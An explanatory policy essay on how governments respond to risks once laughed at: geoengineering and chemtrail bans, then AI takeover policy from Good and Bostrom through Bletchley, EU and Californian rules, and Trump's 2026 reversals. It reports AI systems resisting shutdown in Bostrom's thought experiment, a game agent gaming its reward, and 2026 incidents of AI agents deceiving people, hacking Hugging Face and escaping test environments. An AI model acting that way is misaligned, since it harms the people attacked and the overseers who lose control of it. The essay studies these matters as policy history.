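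The city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously against a third project, in which University of Washington researchers wanted to spray sea-salt particles from the city to study how to brighten clouds. The researchers had not told the public or local leaders well in advance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* attributes the vote to this secrecy rather than to opposition to the idea. The Federation favours research, so it has a reason to prefer that explanation, but it also criticises the researchers. It cites SRM360's list of 14 outdoor experiments completed, cancelled or planned between 2008 and 2028, of which only three have been completed.

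In all three cases, people stopped an experiment with negligible physical effects because of what it might lead to or because nobody had consulted them. They might have let it go ahead if they had found the idea laughable.

### Public money and private balloons

The US government has supported research slowly and on a small scale. Congress gave the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) $4 million for related research in its 2020 budget. In 2021 the US National Academies proposed a five-year research programme costing $100 million to $200 million, with public engagement and strict conditions on outdoor experiments. Congress then asked the White House for a research plan, which appeared in 2023. According to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025), the plan stresses the need to be ready in case someone else uses the technology, but does not endorse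 using it. Congress never funded a programme as large as the academies proposed, though some federal research continues.

Britain went further through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to fund risky science. In 2025, ARIA announced the projects in its £56.8 million Exploring Climate Cooling programme, which also funds studies of governance, as ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) explains. ARIA's programme directors choose their own subjects with little involvement from ministers, so no minister had to champion an unpopular idea. This may explain why Britain moved before countries with bigger science budgets.

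Companies have moved with less supervision. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to customers. Mexico's government responded in January 2023 by announcing that it would ban such experiments. The US Environmental Protection Agency has demanded information from at least one company that released sulphur dioxide, but Hester and Segall report that the agency has written no rules specific to solar geoengineering. Stardust, another start-up, is developing its own reflective particle and raised $60 million in 2025. Hiar reports that Stardust's investors are betting that the world will become hot enough for governments to pay for the technology.

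### Two failures at the United Nations

In March 2019 Switzerland and several other countries asked the UN Environment Assembly to commission an assessment of geoengineering and how to govern it. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed the proposal, and Switzerland withdrew it. In early 2024 Switzerland asked the assembly for a group of experts on solar geoengineering. Some African countries instead wanted a commitment not to use the technology. Other governments would not accept that, and Switzerland withdrew this proposal too.

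Both proposals were only for an official study, which is step 2 on the scale. Asteroids reached that step because one congressional committee wanted a study, but the Assembly normally works by consensus, so a few determined governments can block almost any proposal. Opponents in 2024 also thought that even a study would favour one side, since a panel of experts could make the technology look like a normal policy option.

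Governments may find it harder to agree as their strategic interest in solar geoengineering grows. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) argues that states and companies increasingly seem to be looking for an advantage over rivals while governance lags behind. Two ARIA-funded studies led by the Centre for Future Generations found that politics, strategic competition and national sovereignty tended to drive negotiations more than climate concerns did, and that participants often overlooked the scientific experts.

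### How many people believe in chemtrails

While diplomats argued over a study, some American legislators were trying to ban a secret "chemtrail" spraying programme that did not exist. The white trails behind jet aircraft are condensed water vapour, but believers in chemtrails think they contain toxic chemicals that governments or others spray to change the weather, sterilise people or control their minds. The theory spread in the late 1990s after the US Air Force published a report on weather modification, according to Florida Politics' *Senate passes bill banning geoengineering, weather modification*.

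Surveys give very different figures for belief in chemtrails because their questions differ. Dunning (2026), in *Belief in chemtrails continues to rise*, cites a 2016 survey in which 10% of Americans called the theory completely true and a 2025 survey in which 20% called it partly or completely true. These figures don't show a rise, because another 20% to 30% in the 2016 survey called the theory somewhat true. Including them would suggest a fall, if the two surveys are comparable at all. *Survey work on chemtrails belief* (Morton, 2025), a post to a geoengineering discussion group, reports that a quick search found no public data newer than the 2016 figures.

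The polling firm Rasmussen Reports (2025) got a much higher number, with 44% of 1,012 likely voters saying it was likely that government agencies had been secretly releasing chemicals into the atmosphere, including 20% who thought it very likely. The wording in Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2025) mentions "geoengineering and weather modification activities" but not aircraft trails or poison. Some respondents may have been thinking of cloud seeding, in which operators release particles, usually silver iodide, into clouds to produce rain or snow. Western states have openly paid for it for decades. In the same poll, 60% supported a law like Florida's for their own state, so at least 16% of respondents wanted a ban without thinking secret releases were likely.

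Belief in chemtrails also affects people who know little about the technology. *Conspiracy spillovers and geoengineering* analysed 814,924 tweets with the hashtag #geoengineering from 2009 to 2021 and found that chemtrail theories influenced reactions to geoengineering in Britain, the United States, India and Sweden. People who use that hashtag are not typical of the public, so this finding is harder to interpret than the threats against scientists. David Keith received two death threats from believers that were serious enough to report to the police, according to *Conspiracy theories as engines of connection for enriched public debates*. Such threats could reasonably lead a young researcher to choose another subject, even if nobody had ridiculed the work.

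### Tennessee, 2024

Tennessee became the first state to ban geoengineering, and did so in ten weeks. The bill began on 31 January 2024 as a minor measure about reporting vacancies, and a committee replaced its text with the ban, according to Lowering the Bar's *Tennessee Senate Votes to Ineffectively Ban Something That Doesn’t Exist*. It became law on 11 April (FastDemocracy, 2024).

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 2691* (2024) prohibits releasing chemicals into the air "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight". Its preamble states that "it is documented" that the federal government, or others acting for it, may conduct geoengineering experiments by dispersing chemicals, and that these "may occur" in Tennessee. By using "may" both times, legislators could respond to the belief that spraying was taking place without asserting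 that any had happened.

Senator Frank Niceley was less careful. He told a hearing that on some days the sky looked as if angels "have been playing tic-tac-toe", and that "they" had denied it for years, The Washington Times (2024) reported. According to a reporter's posts in Townhall, the bill's sponsor, Steve Southerland, brought up chemtrails in a private party meeting but not on the Senate floor, where the bill passed without debate. Southerland may have worried about sounding foolish in public, or seen no need to explain a bill that nobody was challenging.

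People then cited the Tennessee bill as evidence that chemtrails are real. *A Tennessee bill doesn’t prove ‘chemtrails’ are real* (Swann, 2024) explains that a legislature can ban something that isn't happening.

### Florida and Louisiana

Florida's ban on weather manipulation began with a hurricane rumour. In October 2024, between Hurricanes Helene and Milton, the Georgia congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene posted that "they" could control the weather. Politicians in both parties dismissed the claim, but a month later the state senator Ileana Garcia introduced a bill, according to WPTV's *Florida bill outlawing weather manipulation clears Senate*. It passed the Senate 28–9 and the House 82–28, and the governor signed it on 20 June 2025 (Plural Policy, 2025).

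Florida had required a licence for weather modification since 1957, but nobody had applied for one in at least ten years. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to geoengineering and weather modification activities* (2025) replaced the licence with a ban. Releasing a substance to affect temperature, weather, climate or sunlight is now a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison and fines of up to $100,000. Airports must report monthly on aircraft carrying equipment for such releases, and the public can report suspected violations online. The act also ended the environment department's authority to study weather modification.

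Garcia, Senator Tom Leek and Senate president Ben Albritton all voted for the bill without endorsing the belief in chemtrails behind it. Garcia said the bill's purpose was "to separate fact from fiction", and Leek told doubters that once the law was in force, "you will know". Albritton said that he had heard the conspiracy theories but that "we should not be shutting down legitimate concerns", as Pittman reported in *Ludicrous ‘chemtrails’ bill in Florida Legislature addresses silly conspiracy theory* (2025).

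Opponents' ridicule did not stop the bill. Representative Ashley Gantt said, "This bill is crazy to me," and Anna Eskamani complained that it did not require anyone to consult a meteorologist before investigating a report. Florida Politics' *‘This bill is crazy’* quotes the House sponsor, Kevin Steele, replying that the last time they had to listen to the science, "we wore masks for nine months". Anger about COVID-19 made scientists' disapproval less embarrassing for a Republican, and perhaps even an advantage. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, had already called such bans a cause for his supporters. The vote fell mostly along party lines, though two Democrats supported the bill in the Senate and two Republicans opposed it in the House.

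Louisiana passed its own ban in 2025 and another law in 2026. The Louisiana Legislature's *SB189* (2026) forbids releasing chemicals "by burning of fuel" with the express purpose of affecting temperature, wording that seems to describe aircraft exhaust. It passed the Senate 29 to 2 and the House 74 to 22, and became law without the governor's signature.

### Laws against something that was not happening

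Florida has documented no violations of its ban, according to Hester and Segall. By Leek's test, people should now know that nobody was modifying the weather there, but a believer can just as easily conclude that the ban worked. The Federation of American Scientists complains that Florida presents the lack of activity as a success. Soon after the law took effect, the state's attorney general blamed floods in Texas on cloud seeding, a claim that meteorologists quickly refuted.

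The Tennessee and Florida bans would give little protection even against what believers fear. Both depend on the purpose of a release, so they would not cover a plot to poison people or control their minds. Each also applies only within its own state, but a real programme could release particles over the ocean or another country, and stratospheric winds would spread them over Florida anyway.

Better federal records might have calmed some of the suspicion. A 1972 law requires anyone who modifies the weather to report it to NOAA, but the agency cannot refuse permission. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office estimated that 78% of initial reports contained at least one error. Readers commenting on both Florida Politics articles also used official research to support their suspicion, citing the White House's 2023 research plan as proof that spraying was already under way.

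Strange beliefs can therefore speed up lawmaking, but they usually don't. Legislators in 38 states introduced 133 bills against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both between 2023 and mid-2026, and only about 3% became law. The Federation of American Scientists counted 70 bills in 29 states in 2026 alone, of which one passed, probably Louisiana's. Minnesota legislators laughed off a bill that would also have banned "xenobiotic electromagnetism", according to SRM360. Here the giggle factor led legislators to what seems to be the right decision.

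The three states with bans also had no active cloud-seeding programmes in 2024, so no water agency or contractor there was likely to fight the bill. Nine other states did have programmes, and five of those have considered bans, but none has passed one. Three bans are too few to rule out chance, but a law that harms nobody's interests is easy to pass, however odd the reason for it. The absurdity heuristic was not much help to legislators either, because solar geoengineering and chemtrails both sound far-fetched, but only solar geoengineering is a real proposal.

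### Research, rules or a promise not to use it

Supporters of research argue that bans prevent people from learning about solar geoengineering. Most knowledge of it comes from computer models, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that its harms to health and crops are hard to measure without outdoor experiments. If another country used the technology, a government that had forbidden research would struggle to judge what was happening. Supporters also think emission cuts may come too late to prevent irreversible damage, such as melting glaciers.

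Hundreds of researchers have signed a 2022 call for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which asks governments to promise not to use the technology, stop funding its development, ban outdoor experiments and refuse patents. Supporters argue that no fair system exists for deciding the planet's temperature, and that research makes use more likely and weakens the case for emission cuts. These arguments don't rely on claims of secret spraying, but chemtrail bills can also ban outdoor experiments, so a critic in Florida who doesn't believe in chemtrails may now sound like a conspiracy theorist. *Conspiracy theories as engines of connection* warns that experts who dismiss believers as irrational may also dismiss reasonable worries about air and food.

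Others want rules before experiments get bigger. Portia Adade Williams, a researcher at Ghana's state science council, told a workshop in September 2026 that if President Trump decided to reflect sunlight, "tomorrow or next week we could be heading to deployment". She added that governance was becoming as important as the science. Hester and Segall propose that American states issue permits, under a system that would let small studies go ahead but require approval for large releases. Alaska is moving from a proposed ban towards this kind of oversight, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026).

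The disagreement is largely about whether someone will use the technology anyway. If someone will, refusing to study it mainly leaves careful governments unprepared, but if no one will, research may create the danger it is meant to guard against. The money going to Stardust makes use more likely than it was in 2006, which strengthens the case for research under strict rules. But the people who want international rules first have a practical problem, because they have been asking for them since 2019 and the companies have not waited.

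Politicians have become more interested since then, though many won't say so. Hiar cites two former government insiders who said in September 2026 that policymakers in the United States and the European Union were privately considering the technology. One of them, Segall, is not neutral, because he and Hester want states to adopt their permit system. If the insiders are right, officials may fear environmentalists or chemtrail believers as much as ridicule. The interest in Washington is mostly on the left, and opinion may divide by party, as it did on gain-of-function research. A campaign called GeoFight is using lawsuits and social media to influence the debate, and could turn Republicans against weather modification, according to Hiar's *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (2026).

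In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for three days to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that is starting to emerge in public but is still deeply divided over money, governance and use. The organiser, Joshua Elliott of Renaissance Philanthropy, attributed the timing to the failure of existing climate policy and Trump's second election.

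## AI takeover: from science fiction to government business

AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power that humans cannot take back, went from being laughed at to being a subject of legislation in under three years. In March 2023, people in the room laughed when a reporter at the White House asked about a prediction that AI would kill everyone on Earth. Seven months later, the United States and 27 other countries signed a declaration that AI could do catastrophic harm. By the end of 2025, a California law covered AI models that evade their developers' control. In September 2026, President Trump called AI takeover a hoax.

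### An argument from 1965

The mathematician I. J. Good, who worked on German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, wrote in 1965 about a machine that could outdo people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes the passage.

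Good's argument explains how machines might overtake people, but not why that would be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose someone tells a system far more capable than people to make paper clips. It can make more with more metal and energy, and none if somebody switches it off, so it has reason to take resources and resist interference. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, because survival and resources help with almost any goal. The machine could be dangerous without being conscious or hating anyone, unlike the machines in many films.

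Engineers already knew a minor version of the problem. Developers who wanted an AI agent to finish a race in a game rewarded it for collecting points, and it learned to drive in circles collecting points without finishing. That does no harm in a game, but Bostrom worried about a system that people could no longer stop.

Famous people took up the warning in 2014. The physicist Stephen Hawking and two AI researchers wrote that the long-term impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" (recounted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). Some researchers made fun of the idea. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, reportedly compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

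Governments hardly reacted. The risk stayed at step 0 of the uptake scale after Good's paper and, at first, after Bostrom's book. In October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which described machines escaping human control but concluded that this should have little effect on current policy, because AI as general as human intelligence was probably decades away. This response reached step 1 at most. Officials gave timing as their reason, and a reasonable person could have agreed in 2016 without finding the idea laughable.

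### What happened in the briefing room

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. The letter asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

On 30 March a reporter told Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary, that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. She said that a "comprehensive process" was under way and mentioned the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 document about safety and civil rights. The reporter then brought up Eliezer Yudkowsky, an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had just written that without an indefinite pause,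 "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did "not sound good".

The official transcript, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter at this point. Jean-Pierre laughed too and remarked on the reporter's delivery. "It sounds crazy," the reporter said. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre repeated that there was a process in place. A moment later, asked about self-aware machines, she said the administration was taking the subject very seriously.

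This exchange is the clearest record of the giggle factor in the history of AI policy, but it is weak evidence that laughter affected decisions. The reporter was plainly inviting a laugh. The soberly worded question got a fuller answer than the alarming one, which fits the Johns Hopkins advice on wording, but both times the spokesperson said there was no policy to announce. The exchange counts as step 1 on the scale because a government spokesperson addressed the subject in public.

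### Seven months to Bletchley

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Within four months, the statement had influenced what politicians said. In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated its warning almost word for word in a speech to the European Parliament. On its own, her speech was another example of step 1.

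Britain then hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The governments attending, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also agreed to support a scientific report on the risks (step 2), and Britain announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models (step 3).

The United States went further by adopting a binding rule (step 4). Two days before the summit, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The order's definition of a risky model included one that could evade human control through deception. An aide later said that a *Mission: Impossible* film had added to Biden's concern. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

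### The official words for losing control

Four official texts from 2023 to 2025 name the danger, in increasingly concrete language.

| Text | Words about control | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | None |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control" | None; it informs governments |
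| EU code of practice for general-purpose models, 2025 | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Voluntary, but a way of complying with a binding law |
| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Binding |

The International AI Safety Report is the study that governments agreed at Bletchley to support. Bengio chaired it, and about 30 countries nominated experts to advise on it. The report calls loss of control a hypothetical future scenario and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

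The EU's code has more practical effect. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their most capable models, and the code explains how. Loss of control is one of four such risks that every signatory has to consider. Bengio also worked on the code, after the Commission appointed him to chair one of the drafting groups.

California's law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. A model that evades control counts as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Engineers and lawyers can apply that threshold without an opinion about human extinction.

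An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, would have required safety testing and made companies legally liable for disasters. Bareis and colleagues criticise the bill's "distinctly alarmist" framing and quote its aim of reducing harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed the milder law a year later. The second law was more soberly worded, but it also dropped the testing and liability rules that companies had fought hardest, so the change in wording may not explain why he signed it.

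### Less talk and more law in 2025

While officials were finishing the code and the Californian law, governments mostly stopped talking about extinction. Brookings notes that the third international summit, in Paris in February 2025, moved away from existential risk. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

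So binding action increased in a year when official attention fell, probably because rules take time to put into effect. European negotiators agreed the AI Act's rules on large models in December 2023, a month after Bletchley, and work on the code began the following autumn. By the time politicians lost interest, civil servants already had a legal duty to do the work and a deadline for it. The asteroid search similarly continued through years of little interest once NASA had a programme to run.

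### "Hoax Buster"

In July 2026, AI models belonging to OpenAI attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. It was one of several hacks that year in which AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, deceived people. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He cited the attack and warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that slowing down would be worth the drawbacks.

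Trump replied on 14 September in a series of social media posts. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him calling himself "the Hoax Buster" and mocking the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". Amodei had written about software spreading through computer networks, which is harder to ridicule than an army of robots.

In the posts, Trump also made arguments unrelated to how strange the risk seems. He said that only China would benefit from restrictions, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He also compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he has long called a hoax too. Climate change doesn't sound like science fiction, so a risk evidently doesn't have to seem fictional for him to dismiss it. He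 would still have had economic and strategic reasons to oppose limits on AI if its risks had sounded ordinary.

Trump's position soon became more complicated. The following week, during a visit by President Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. On 29 September Trump promised not to support guardrails, then later that day signed an accord with the heads or senior executives of six AI and chip companies. The companies promised stronger internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to read the auditors' reports. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that they were already doing some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it "may make sense" to make the steps law over time.

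On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as its other leader. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and the Treasury secretary as members. Trump likes to call AI "super intelligence", so the government gave its plan to lead the world in AI a name that Bostrom had used for the danger.

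The Force is hard to place on the uptake scale. It looks like an office, which would be step 3, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. But its stated job, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), is to keep America ahead and protect Americans' interests. That description does not mention loss of control. Calling the Force step 3 for AI takeover would be premature until it does some work on the subject.

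In early November, days after the midterm elections, Trump told the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails." Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he was open to working with Democrats on them, but not if they put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. In about two months he had gone from denying the danger to accepting that there was some, though he still rejected strong rules.

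### Which explanations fit the dates?

People explain the change since 2022 in at least five ways, and the order of events rules out some of the stronger versions.

Visible progress in AI fits the first shift best. Good's reasoning had been available for 57 years when ChatGPT appeared, and officials in several countries took it up within a year. Local American officials also became much more supportive of regulating AI between 2022 and 2023. But AI kept improving through 2025 as governments lost interest, so progress alone can't explain what they did. Beliefs about progress may have mattered more. In July 2025 Brookings argued that improvement had slowed and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research. That judgment looked wrong fourteen months later, when Amodei gave AI's growing ability to build its successors as a reason to slow down.

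Hawking and Musk spoke out in 2014 with little result, so endorsement by famous people was not enough by itself. Hinton and Bengio differed in that they had built the technology, much as the biologists who called for the Asilomar conference had developed recombinant DNA. Bengio signed the March 2023 letter, which Jean-Pierre discussed respectfully, and Hinton left Google before the first summit and the first binding rule. This explanation is hard to separate from the previous one, though, because Hinton said the new models had changed his mind about how soon the danger might arrive.

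The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war appeared on 30 May 2023, after governments had already begun to act. Britain had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models in April, and the White House had summoned the heads of AI companies in early May. Von der Leyen clearly took her wording from the comparison. Its effect on rules is harder to see, because the official definitions in the table refer to control and don't mention extinction.

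The attack on Hugging Face can't explain the four official texts or an executive order on AI that Trump signed in June 2026, because it came after all of them. It could have influenced the events of that autumn, since Amodei cited it and it fits most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. But Trump's most prominent response to the warnings that followed was to call them a hoax. The accord came two weeks later, at a meeting meant to calm Americans' fears about AI, and Trump spent part of that day promising that data centres would become popular. Voters in both parties were fighting data centres in their own towns, and an election was five weeks away. Local anger about electricity bills may have contributed as much to the accord as the attack did.

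Organised campaigners had been warning about AI for two decades before 2023, so their presence doesn't explain why governments acted when they did. But once governments were interested, the campaigners' work affected what they did. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety wrote the two open statements, and the center helped write SB 1047. In Kingdon's terms, they had problems and proposals ready when the policy window opened. ControlAI's campaign in Britain has also been well organised, but no government there has passed the law it wants.

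Progress in AI probably made it possible for governments to consider the risk of AI takeover, and respected insiders made it easier for politicians to take it seriously. This is roughly what the strangeness argument predicts, since ChatGPT made the idea seem less like fiction. But ChatGPT also made powerful AI look more likely. An official who cared only about probability, and not about ridicule, would have changed position at the same time, so we can't tell from the timing whether it mattered more that the risk seemed less strange or that it seemed more likely.

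### Did the warnings serve the AI companies?

Some critics think that governments took up the risk because it suited the industry. The journalist Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953 American cigarette companies decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies use a new tactic, exaggerating future dangers. This is meant to make present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small and to make the companies seem the only ones able to manage the technology. In 2023 the EU was negotiating the AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. Von der Leyen's speech repeated the extinction warning and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

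The law professor Ryan Calo, writing in Undark in 2023, suggested two motives companies might have for warning of extinction, though he accepted that most of the signatories were sincere. Talking about a hypothetical disaster costs a company much less than fixing biased or inaccurate products, and describing a technology as powerful enough to end the world helps to sell it. Calo predicted that action on extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories.

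Other critics focused on governments' limited attention rather than on motives. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues pointed out that governments pass only so many laws a year. They thought a takeover very unlikely because AI depends on people for power, chips and repairs, and fully automating that supply chain would take long enough to give warning. They compared the risk to that of asteroids, on which society spends relatively little because other problems are more urgent. But that comparison can also support a modest programme on AI takeover. The United States pays for planetary defence without treating asteroids as a top priority, and nobody has shown that this has delayed action on climate change.

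The companies did stand to gain from the warnings, and Kayser-Bril is right that the executives who called for a pause in 2023 did not pause. But the tobacco comparison holds only if the industry wanted roughly the same thing, and it has never been united. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who with his co-authors called extinction risk an illusion, is a vice president at Google. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, says people overstate the dangers of AI, and he and Trump agreed about this on the phone during a podcast in September 2026.

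A survey gives some indication of what industry staff below the leadership think. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), industry engineers and researchers averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57. Only about 18 respondents were from industry, and they don't set company policy, but their answers suggest that if the warning were an industry line, many of the industry's own staff did not accept it.

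The events of September 2026 are also hard to explain with the theory. Amodei and Altman were asking to slow down their own business, and share prices slipped at the prospect. Trump found the request odd and concluded that they were bad businessmen. A critic could answer that large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or that they prefer rules they helped to write. The accord fits that suspicion well because it relies on companies hiring their own auditors.

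Calo's prediction was about half right. The warnings led to summits and reports, but also to legal duties in California and Europe that not all companies had wanted.

Experiments on the public found little sign that extinction headlines distract people from present harms, but legislators could behave differently. The best test is the AI Act, which includes rules on discrimination and surveillance alongside those on systemic risk, so one did not crowd out the other when the EU passed it. Kayser-Bril complains that von der Leyen later pushed to weaken much of the act. But European governments and companies had reasons for wanting lighter rules that didn't depend on distraction by extinction risk, including fear of falling behind the United States.

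In a more academic criticism, Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support, such as guesses about when machines might become conscious. Their criticism of that literature is fair, but they searched for papers in September 2024, before the hacks of 2026, and left out the blogs and books where much of the debate takes place. They also suggest, less convincingly, that Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. That is hard to reconcile with Vance's speech in Paris or Trump's posts.

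### Officials who remain unconvinced

People worried about AI takeover have the opposite complaint, that officials still don't take it seriously. Brookings agreed in 2025 that policymakers were "inclined to dismiss these concerns as overblown and speculative", but thought they were right to, because the danger was far off and other problems were more pressing. The Obama White House had argued along the same lines in 2016. (Brookings discloses that it receives money from Meta, an AI developer.)

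Many experts have agreed with officials who think this way. In Field's survey, 77% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, and 42% thought that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about. An official who consulted several of these experts could easily have received conflicting advice.

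Many of the experts also didn't know the argument. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term, and the people least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned. Field thinks explaining the concepts would help, but it may be that people who already worry are more likely to read about them. Only 10% of those invited took part, and about a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, so the share of all experts who are worried might be lower. AI has also changed enough since the survey that some of the 42% have probably reconsidered.

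Both complaints can be partly right. A politician can repeat the warning in a speech, which the industry's critics object to, and then do nothing to reduce the risk, which the worried people object to.

### Who can make a company do anything?

The incidents of 2026 tested what governments could do beyond making statements. In October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The inquiry had begun that summer, so the FTC was probably already investigating the companies when Trump called the danger a hoax.

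The FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents under its power to stop unfair and deceptive business practices. The interviewed officials recommended this kind of familiar framing, though the agency may have chosen it only because no federal law deals with AI systems that escape control. The FTC can use this power to punish a company for misleading its customers about safety, but it is less clear that it could punish one that was honest about a dangerous model. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he is supposed to keep American AI ahead while investigating two of the companies responsible for its lead.

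The EU already had a law in place, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission can now inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. The EU is therefore at step 4 for this risk, as is California. The US federal government has an accord that is only morally binding.

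Even the European law, the strongest AI law in the world, may not cover what happened. It exempts some research, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption puts the companies' internal testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the law would not apply to a model that escaped during a test before its release.

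## Films and novels that reached policymakers

Three American presidents reportedly became more worried about a risk after watching a film or reading a novel. In most of these cases officials were already working on the problem, so the story probably affected the timing or emphasis of policy more than whether the government acted. However, fiction usually gets the blame when people laugh at a serious warning. Richard Clarke thought people giggled about asteroids partly because of Bruce Willis's asteroid film, and Trump answered warnings about AI by joking about marching robots.

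The evidence is weak because almost all of it is anecdotal. It depends on what one or two people remembered, and journalists like to repeat a story about a president and a film. If a president watches fifty thrillers and asks a useful question after one, we hear only about that one because nobody records the rest.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames*, a teenager unwittingly breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a third world war. Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened, according to *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016). A few days later, he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the government's most sensitive computers. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much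 worse than you think".

Fifteen months of memos, working groups and studies followed, as Kaplan recounts in an extract from his book *Dark Territory* on the Barnes & Noble website. They ended in September 1984 with a confidential presidential directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

This is the strongest evidence that fiction has influenced policy, because Reagan's question and the directive were about the same problem and the steps between them are clear. But Vessey needed only a week to answer, so somebody in the military must already have known how vulnerable the computers were. The government would probably have adopted such a policy anyway as it came to depend more on computers, though perhaps some years later.

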